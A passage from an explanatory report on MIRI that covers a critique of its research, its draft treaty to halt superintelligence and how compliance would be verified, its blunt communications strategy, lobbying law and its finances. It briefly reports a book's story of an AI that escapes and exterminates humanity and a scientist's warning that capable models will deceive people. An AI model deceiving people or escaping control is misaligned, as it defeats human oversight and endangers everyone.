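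Kosoy also criticises how MIRI ran its research. She says it made important progress but missed an opportunity to do much more. She thinks it was something of an echo chamber, too attached to its founders' ideas, and poorly organised. She says hubris gave it a "not invented here" attitude, which led it to neglect existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. According to her, reviewers pointed this out to Open Philanthropy in 2016, but such an attitude reinforces itself.

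She was uncomfortable saying any of this while MIRI was paying her, although she stresses that it never pressed her to keep quiet. Her work for MIRI makes her criticism more informative than a stranger's, but as an outside associate she saw only part of how it was organised. She is better placed to judge the neglected literature, because her own group builds on learning theory and has published in that field's conferences and journals. However, her research agenda competes with MIRI's, and it has not yet produced a method for aligning a real system either.

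If Kosoy is right, MIRI's research was slow partly because of how MIRI worked, and its leaders were wrong to assume that others would be equally slow. She also considers their pessimism overconfident. She thinks people understand AI and agency so poorly that they should be worried, but also unsure about nearly everything, including how soon dangerous AI will arrive. She wants researchers who share her aims to build their own organisations, conferences, academic labs and perhaps journals, and to run experiments that test the theory. Most contributors would need at least doctoral-level knowledge and skills.

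### AI tools and the search for the right question

The pace of the research may also be changing because AI has become so good at mathematics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Demski told AFFINE that Claude Opus 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, because he could now keep making progress. AFFINE's organisers found the newer Claude Fable much better still at technical mathematics.

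This weakens the argument that agent foundations can't finish in time, which MIRI's leaders made before such tools existed. How much depends on which part of the work takes longest. AFFINE's organisers think the slow part is finding the right question. Developers can train a model to solve well-specified problems because a program can check the answers, but no program can check whether a definition captures what people meant by "trust" or "agency". People also find it hard to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. The organisers therefore expect progress to depend on people who "actually get the problem", even if AI does most of the proving.

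They have an interest in this conclusion, since they train people to find such questions, but the history of logical induction supports it. Logical induction replaced two incompatible methods with a single new criterion. An AI prover could have helped enormously with the theorems that followed from the criterion, but without the criterion it might have extended the older methods instead.

None of this shows that AI will stay bad at framing questions, and the organisers based their forecast partly on extrapolating from how companies train models now. AISI's question about Kosoy's work includes both kinds of task. Once somebody proposes a way for an agent to express its hypotheses, proving that the agent can plan quickly using it is a well-defined problem. Researchers would still have to devise that method and decide whether an agent that satisfied the theorem would be safe.

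## The international halt that MIRI proposes

MIRI calls for a halt, in which governments would stop progress toward superintelligence everywhere and enforce the stop for as long as the danger lasts. A halt has no fixed end date, whereas a pause is meant to be temporary and usually has a stated length or a condition for ending it. A ban on superintelligence alone would be narrower, because it could leave companies free to build everything short of the finished system. An off switch is the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous AI projects if governments later decide to, so creating one would not by itself stop any project.

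MIRI asks for the halt first, with the off switch as a fallback. According to MIRI's *Summary* of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper by its technical governance team, only a global halt is a sufficient response, but governments that are not ready for one should start building the means to impose it. Building the off switch could take years. People who disagree about whether to halt might still agree that humanity should be able to. If a disaster then frightened everyone, governments could use the off switch for a short pause and spend that time arranging a long halt.

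### From the *TIME* article to a draft agreement

Yudkowsky's *TIME* article of March 2023 already contained the main parts of the later drafts. He wanted a worldwide limit on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would lower the limit as algorithms improved. He also wanted countries to track the chips and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

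*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), written outside MIRI, proposed a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute in November 2023, before MIRI had produced a legal text of its own. MIRI's first draft came with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book. In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, the writers say that members of both houses of Congress had asked them which laws would help. They describe themselves as "not policy experts", and MIRI's technical governance team wrote the draft. In a note to the draft, MIRI advises against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. The team still works on smaller steps in case governments want them.

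That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) released the team's fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles, with historical precedents and replies to objections. They admit that the political will does not exist yet. In an appendix they sketch a gradual route, in which the United States and China first exchange declarations and set up hotlines, then disclose their most important systems and large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. They present this as one possible path and don't recommend it over others.

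In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues connect the agreement to a public call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Besides banning superintelligence itself, Article I of their agreement would have countries promise not to permit activities that "materially advance toward" it, because nobody knows where the point of no return is and a developer could pass it by accident.

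### What countries would agree to

The agreement would start with the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members and would act only by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, examine models and adjust the technical limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

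**Training.** The limits depend on compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden |

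The top limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The technical body could make exceptions for safe activities such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. People could keep using existing models.

**Chips.** Under the draft agreement, countries would register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and house it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. A broken chip would count as working until somebody certified its destruction. Countries would have 120 days to finish the register, although an appendix allows about two years to find the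 clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

**Research.** Governments would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips or ways to make them. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it. Because a halt would put many AI researchers out of work, they also cite a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs.

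A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would let countries sabotage or bomb facilities to prevent superintelligence, including in countries that never joined. The attacking countries would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and they could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government.

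**Ending the halt.** The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a long record of success and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The draft leaves the exact conditions open. One reader who agreed with much of it complained that it blurs the claim that the world needs to halt for decades with the claim that it might need to. The text fits the second claim better, since the drafters want an agreement that can last for decades but accept that leaders may later decide on a shorter halt.

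A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Past arms treaties were easier to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, which had a term of 15 years, perhaps the closest comparison. The drafters worry about the example of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

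### How inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart described many of the methods for checking compliance in a November 2024 paper. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the paper groups them by what a country would want to know about its rival: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for large training runs, and what the resulting models can do.

Inspectors can find out where chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and leaving cameras behind. They could do this almost immediately with existing technology. A less intrusive method has the chip exchange signals with several servers whose locations are known. Signals take time to travel, so the delays show roughly where the chip is. But a capable government could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it to answer from somewhere else.

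Checking what chips are doing is harder, because most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. One method has the operator log everything the chips do. Inspectors pick entries at random, run the same computation on hardware that both sides trust, and compare the results. They need to check only a small share of the log. If an operator hides a training run by falsifying 300 entries and inspectors repeat one entry in a hundred, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. That figure holds only if the log covers every chip, which is one reason inspectors would also measure power use and network traffic.

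They could also make large training runs physically difficult. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so slow connections between them would mostly prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. MIRI warns that anyone cheating might get around this as methods for training across scattered sites improve.

A country could test what a rival's model can do by running it inside a secure part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip would confirm that the model is the one its owner trained or uses, so that nobody could substitute a weaker one. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and the science of testing models is immature. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report on their own use. Until then,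 inspectors would have to remain on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

Research leaves less physical evidence than training, so inspectors would interview scientists, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. About 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them. But a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by the same MIRI team, is a first attempt at this problem, and its abstract describes the work as early.

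### A run just under the threshold

A company could legally carry out a training run of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, 10% below the top limit, but only under close supervision. It would have to show inspectors all its code and data before starting, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could ask for copies of the half-trained model and stop the run if its abilities worried them. The company could not lower its count by using less precise arithmetic, because each less precise operation would still count as one.

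A run just below 10<sup>22</sup> operations is a harder case because nobody has to report it. With 16 H100s it takes about a week. A developer might train one model through a long series of such runs, and the draft does not clearly say whether their operations count toward one total. The drafters could fix this by counting all the compute that has gone into a model. For now the main protection is the limit on chips, since a hundred of these runs would take 16 H100s two years. Linking several small clusters to work on the same task would not get the developer around this limit, because together they would count as one large cluster.

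The table shows how long a training run takes on clusters of different sizes. The first two columns of times come from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips work at half their maximum speed. The last column multiplies the second of these by 100 to show a run much closer to the scale of today's leading models.

| H100s | 10<sup>22</sup> operations | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
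|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | 12 days |

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Now suppose that every country obeys the compute limits but researchers keep finding better ways to train models. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* operations achieves what once took

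> *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> operations.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that *g* has been about 3. After 4.2 years at that rate, a run at the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would match one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would be too powerful to leave unregistered, as ordinary home computers eventually would be. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

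Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' worth of progress in one step. This is why they want to restrict research, although they think such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided strong evidence that they were right to worry. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That is less than a hundred times the draft's top limit, a smaller gap than outsiders had usually assumed.

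In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute, and feared that clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest could still have taken more compute. That is fair, but even a few frontier models below 10<sup>26</sup> make the gap smaller than people had assumed.

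There are two reasons to think compute limits would still help. First, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to test their ideas. Inspectors who control large clusters would therefore also slow the search for better algorithms. Second, some algorithms help mainly at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Some of what companies have learned from their largest runs may therefore be less useful to somebody who has to stay below 10<sup>24</sup> operations, though nobody outside the companies knows how much less.

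On balance, Kaplan's account strengthens the case for restricting research and suggests that a treaty limiting only compute would be inadequate. It also suggests that the numbers in MIRI's draft are out of date. Scher and colleagues chose them for the algorithms of mid-2025 and warned that models trained at the limit might be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

The drafters concentrated on stopping new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They wrote that if AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be more intrusive. AI is now at least close to that level of automation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which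 evaluates AI models. METR found capabilities improving about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing research. Outsiders can't fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right, a halt that began today would have to limit what existing models may work on.

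### Whether rivals would cheat

Secret training at the frontier would be difficult. Data centres with 100,000 H100s are large and hot, and they use as much electricity as a small city. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be hard below 100. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could break the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. Inspectors would therefore have much longer to catch the more dangerous violation, as long as algorithms did not improve. They would also have to find chips that are already missing, since smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

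A country that cheats openly is harder to stop. It could expel the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s and complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 12 days, and the draft allows five of those days just for an explanation. If countries destroyed their AI chips and chip factories, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end most safe uses of AI.

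In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses game theory to study how long a pause could last. In his model, two countries keep cooperating as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from the agreement. If available compute grows during the pause, a secret project can reach the frontier faster, which leaves less time to respond. In his main example, cooperation holds for about 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. These figures depend on the example, but they are far short of decades. MIRI's draft would let the council limit the growth in compute by restricting chip production, though the council would have to agree to use that power.

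Inspectors would need the consent of the whole Executive Council to visit a suspected secret site, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, lets such an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. The drafters rely partly on each country's spies to make up for the weaker rule. A veto would also look suspicious, but suspicion without an inspection could push a country towards using force.

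### War and the abuse of power

Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a common threat. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would attack a project they believed could kill everyone, whether or not a treaty allowed the attack, and that clear rules would deter such projects and limit the violence. They cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

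Iran had no nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind a nuclear power outside the agreement, and the draft offers no good way to deal with such a country. The council would review every attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block it from condemning their own attacks. The risk of war is therefore real, and whether it is worth taking depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. MIRI thinks that is very likely.

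Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. This argument is more persuasive to someone who thinks companies may solve alignment soon. MIRI thinks nobody would control the superintelligence, so extinction is its stronger reason to accept the risk of abuse. Scher and colleagues also propose to limit abuse by defining the agency's powers narrowly and involving several countries in its decisions.

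### What the world would give up

The agreement would preserve present AI services and encourage specialised systems for uses such as drug discovery. It would also prevent the development of better general-purpose models, and therefore any cures or other discoveries that only those models could produce. This is a large sacrifice, because general-purpose models have recently made real contributions to mathematics, and an exemption for specialised systems would not replace them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft before its release, Scher said that an ideal treaty would be both cheap and effective, and conceded that this one would not fully achieve that.

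His team replies that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Many people who accept that figure might still prefer a plan that gives up less. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than one year. This would keep more of the benefits and need much of the same verification as a halt. But it works only if people can tell when the next step is safe, and MIRI doubts that they can. The drafters similarly argue against waiting to pause later, because by the time a model's dangerous abilities are obvious, the model already exists.

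### Whether China would join

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo published in April and updated in October, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to MIRI's idea of an off switch. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for a global framework based on consensus. In September 2026 the country's main body for AI standards warned of AI that improves itself and might exceed human control.

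Chinese scientists are blunter. Yi Zeng, a leader of China's AI safety institute, told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Andrew Yao, another of the institute's leaders, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

The memo is good evidence that senior Chinese officials take loss of control seriously and would discuss it, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a halt, since none of the official statements in it includes an offer to stop training larger models or admit American inspectors. Several officials also want the United Nations to lead, while MIRI's draft gives control to a two-member council. MIRI chose the statements to make a case, so the memo contains nothing from officials who want China to move faster.

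Recent diplomacy is discouraging too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) notes. The 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also failed to agree on a final document, even after negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft.

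But China is behind, which gives it a reason to join that the United States lacks. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan. In Gan's model, this loss would come slowly, because a country that is catching up learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Even so, the US government may be at least as hard to persuade as China's.

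## How MIRI campaigns and who pays for it

MIRI campaigns the way it does because it asks for so much. In May 2024 Duleba, who ran its communications, said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) worldwide. She doubted that ordinary politics could achieve this. Politicians form coalitions by trading concessions, so she expected most bills meant to keep humanity alive to end up as ineffective compromises. She thought lawmakers would do enough only if they believed that misaligned AI smarter than people would kill everyone, including their own children.

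### Blunt by choice

The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Campaigners often try to shift it gradually, each time asking for slightly more than seems acceptable. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the window rather than shift it.

In her first year at MIRI, several people advised her to be more diplomatic, keep well within the range of accepted opinion and build up credibility instead of losing it by being weird. She declined, mainly because she thought a diluted message would never get people to accept a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. Plenty of organisations already took the diplomatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public. She also thought audiences had grown numb to political talk and could tell when someone was manipulating them. She accepted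 that some people would take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it, at least for a while.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Some of them can't check MIRI's claims themselves, so Duleba also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly people from national security who are used to thinking carefully about risk. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI would keep talking to very technical readers too, partly because she wanted somebody to hold it to a high standard. But she didn't expect MIRI to convince a supermajority of recognised AI experts, or think it had to. That is risky, because a lawmaker who can't follow the argument may well ask one of those experts.

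Duleba divided the material into "rock" content, such as a book or a website, which stays useful for years, and "wave" content, which responds to the news and is soon forgotten. Someone might first hear of MIRI on a talk show, look it up, read the book, and then subscribe to a newsletter that keeps the subject in mind. MIRI found gaps almost everywhere in this cycle and decided to start with rock content: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for everything the book had to leave out.

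Duleba also said her team would not organise protests, though some staff attended them on their own account. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because she thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI was already short of his time and energy and she wanted to find another spokesperson. Soares has since done much of that job. The headline of Gioino's October 2026 profile in *Fortune* calls Soares an "AI kills all humans guy", so he has evidently kept the blunt tone.

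### What bluntness costs

Mitch Howe joined the communications team in mid-2024, after nineteen years as a high school English teacher. At the end of that year he explained the team's rules in *Communications in Hard Mode*. Its writers avoid euphemisms, label their guesses as guesses, and don't use arguments they know are weak. They also state MIRI's actual position, that the world needs a halt that might have to last for decades, rather than exaggerating it as a bargaining tactic.

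The rules made the team slow. Howe found its output over those six months disappointing and admitted that "our bar is so high we struggle to get over it". He also wanted people to enjoy reading MIRI's work, but readers used to marketing might mistake lively prose for a sales pitch and discount it.

One reader approved of the candour but thought MIRI overstated its certainty. Experts disagree enormously about how hard alignment is, and he argued that an organisation which gives only its own estimate looks insular. He wanted MIRI to say that some experts put the danger at 99% and others at 1%, so nobody knows, which he thought was alarming enough. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI speaks for itself and had never claimed to represent a consensus. The employee added that "if we build it we all die" can be true even if alignment is fairly easy, provided developers build superintelligence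 before solving it. Another commenter thought an AI system that took over might spend a tiny part of its resources on keeping people alive, and gave only a 25–50% chance that "we all die" would describe the result well.

The reader later conceded that some people would hear "a 50% chance of survival" and want to take the risk, which is a point in favour of MIRI's approach. Still, MIRI could present its own view alongside the range of expert opinion without breaking any of Howe's rules. One of those rules is to express uncertainty, which is hard to do in a slogan.

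### Two teams and the law on charities

MIRI now has a communications team, which tries to alert the world to the danger of superintelligence, and a technical governance team, which works out what governments could do about it. At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time staff, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI then advertised for between two and eight more, and hoped to hire them within three months (MIRI, 2025). The roles included someone to manage social media, someone to build a network of journalists and video makers, and an analyst to find out which explanations work. Most salaries would be between $80,000 and $160,000, but MIRI invited any national media figure "worth $500k/yr" to get in touch.

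The governance team has grown too. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) announced that its new members included Brian Abeyta, formerly the director for Pakistan at the White House National Security Council, and Robi Rahman, a data scientist who had worked with the research group Epoch. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers have mostly been the ones who talk to officials.

US law restricts how they can do it. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), named after the section of the tax code that covers charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in return the charity may not support or oppose any candidate for office. It may lobby, meaning try to influence specific legislation, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, the law lets charities choose a numerical limit instead: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes,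 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next, and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. For a charity that spends $8 million a year, the limit in millions of dollars is roughly

> 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.55.

A charity of about MIRI's size could spend roughly $550,000 a year on lobbying. It could spend at most a quarter of that urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

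Most of what MIRI does doesn't count toward the lobbying limit. A charity can tell anyone that superintelligence is dangerous, publish research that presents the facts fairly, and testify at a committee's written request. A treaty counts as legislation only once the US government begins to negotiate it, so MIRI can promote its draft agreement fairly freely for now. When Duleba asked readers to vote with AI risk in mind, she named no candidate, so the request didn't violate the ban on supporting or opposing candidates.

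The limit on lobbying may matter more in future. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* says the governance team's next job is to turn general plans into "shovel-ready packages" for politicians, including the exact legislative steps that would require chips to report how people use them. Urging Congress to pass a bill with that requirement would count as lobbying.

### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. In it they make MIRI's case for a halt.

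They begin with how developers make modern AI, which they describe as "grown, not crafted" because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. They argue that such a system will end up with the wrong goals and that people would lose a conflict with it. The middle of the book is a story about a fictional AI system that escapes and exterminates humanity. They then explain why they consider alignment unusually hard, and call for a worldwide halt.

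Soares hoped the book would get public figures to discuss the danger openly. He wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that if they did, it would no longer feel like something to mention only "in hushed tones". The endorsements were an early test of this. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a pre-publication post, reports that more people than expected were willing to endorse a book with such a blunt title. They included the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. This is some evidence for Duleba's approach, though people who agree to endorse a book are not a representative sample of those who see its cover.

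The book entered the *New York Times* list at number 7 for combined print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings cover a single week, so they show a strong start but not total sales. At one point before publication, about 5,000 people had preordered it. MIRI gives no sales total in its fundraiser, but reports that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares, on programmes such as *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's podcast, had millions of views. By June 2026 there were editions in seven other languages, with German and Mandarin editions expected. MIRI has also given away 1,000 electronic copies, as it announced in the autumn.

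MIRI never expected to earn money from the book. Producing and promoting it cost far more than it brought in, and the communications team spent almost all of 2025 on it.

The online supplement is the detailed reference that Duleba had planned. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to answer objections at greater length than would suit a popular book. For example, some critics argue that a system trained on human writing will pick up human values, which the supplement covers under the chapters on how AI is made.

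### Hearings, consultations and daily news

MIRI was in contact with officials before it set out its new strategy in January 2024. Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to the US Senate's forum on AI introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Two years later, he testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons about the race to build superintelligence.

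The governance team does much of the less visible work, such as answering requests for comment from government bodies and briefing officials. In 2024 and 2025 it joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, where it tried to make the rules cover the danger of misaligned AI as well as other risks. Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how countries could verify an agreement. In early 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, according to 4o4-ai's *MIRI Newsletter 125*, a summary of MIRI's March newsletter.

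With the book finished, MIRI planned to produce less new material in 2026 and instead use what it already had, help other people warn their own audiences, and respond faster to events. Some of its work since then fits this plan. When an independent film, *The AI Doc*, reached cinemas in March, MIRI asked its supporters to help make it a success, though its only part in the film was interviews with two of its staff. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days. MIRI also advertises marches in its newsletter but leaves others to organise them.

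AI StopWatch, a news channel that part of the communications team launched in May 2026, fits the plan less well because it requires new writing every day. The writers post two to five items a day, seven days a week, and each evening gather them into a digest, which they also release as a 10-to-20-minute podcast. In *Against the AI framing multiverse*, Howe explains that he wanted a site he could recommend to his mother, his member of Congress, or a journalist new to the subject.

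He thinks such people struggle because press coverage of AI rests on contradictory assumptions. Some articles assume that AI will take every job, and others that it is a useless scam. Over six months he and his colleagues collected roughly 3,400 articles, videos and other items. They had the AI model Claude Opus identify up to four unstated assumptions in each and group these by theme once a week. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, coverage that shared the suspect's fear for humanity's survival rose modestly, but there was soon far more coverage that treated this fear as scaremongering or a sales pitch. Howe calls the method crude, and since an AI model did the sorting, the results are best treated as impressions.

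StopWatch also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* says MIRI hopes that readers drawn by these subjects will become more willing to consider its view of the long-term danger. This is closer to ordinary persuasion than anything in the 2024 strategy. It doesn't break the rule against hidden motives, because MIRI has said what it is doing and the channel's tagline is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction". But Howe is also happy to supply "ammunition" to people who want to stop the AI race for their own reasons, and Duleba thought coalitions of that kind would weaken good laws.

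### Spending and reserves

From 2019 to 2024 MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. In December 2024 it expected to have spent $5.6 million that year and to have $16 million left, enough for just over two years. It called off a fundraiser planned for that winter because it did not urgently need money. Its costs had been lower than expected, and its investments in shares and bonds had done well.

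These reserves confirm that MIRI did not close the agent foundations team for lack of money. Its total spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, as it moved money from one kind of work to another. Money could still have influenced the decision indirectly, since MIRI aims to keep at least two years' spending in reserve, and paying the team's salaries left less for the teams it wanted to build. It also didn't know whether the funders of alignment research would pay for a campaign. But MIRI could have afforded to keep the team for longer if its leaders had thought it worthwhile.

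MIRI's median forecast for its 2026 spending was $8 million, with a chance of more than $10 million if it grew quickly. The figures in the breakdown below don't add up exactly because MIRI rounded them.

| | Staff | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

The $2.3 million for "research" is mostly for technical governance, though MIRI still supports a small amount of in-house alignment research. A donor who saw only the heading could easily misunderstand this. Between $0.6 million and $1 million of the total was for people MIRI had yet to hire.

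### The donors

MIRI expected its reserves to fall to $10 million by the end of 2025, enough for 15 months at its new rate of spending. In December it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million to extend that to two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million.

Individual donors gave $1,802,437, and with matching money MIRI raised $3.4 million, about 57% of its goal. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) nevertheless describes this as its most successful fundraiser. In 2019, MIRI raised about $601,000 from some 260 donors. The 2025 campaign started slowly, and 71% of the donations arrived on or after Christmas Day.

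About 350 people gave, 195 of them for the first time. The 155 returning donors provided 62% of the money. If that share excludes the matching money, a returning donor gave about $7,200 on average and a new one about $3,500. MIRI's worry that people who had supported its mathematics would not pay for a campaign was partly unfounded, though the figures don't show how many former donors decided against giving. MIRI also attracted more new donors than returning ones, with a case that is much easier to explain than its mathematics.

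Two much larger gifts followed. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the goal, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune has been the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. His gift is larger than the $7.7 million Open Philanthropy granted in 2020, MIRI's largest grant at the time.

MIRI reports that the donations roughly tripled its reserves. The $16.3 million in new money, added to the $10 million MIRI expected to have left, comes to about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at $8 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor gave 89% of the new money. The other donors gave the rest, and MIRI would not have received the matching money without them.

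### What donors can ask to see

During the fundraiser, a forum user asked MIRI for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The user suggested that for any projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still share the hours spent, the rough type of work, and whether they were still running.

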